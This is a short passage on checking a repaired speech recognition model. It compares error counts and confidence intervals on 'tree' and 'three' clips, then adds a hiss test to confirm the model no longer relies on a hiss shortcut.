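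On the new clips of "tree", the control model makes 115 errors and the repaired one makes 34. The 95% confidence intervals for the error rates are 9.7% to 13.6% and 2.4% to 4.7%. Errors on "three" go from 30 to 33, so the repair has not just made the model output "tree" more often. The engineer then adds hiss before the word in 500 quiet new clips that both models get right. This causes 135 errors in the control model and 5 in the repaired one, which suggests that the improvement came from removing the shortcut. The engineer can now examine the 34 remaining errors, starting with their labels.
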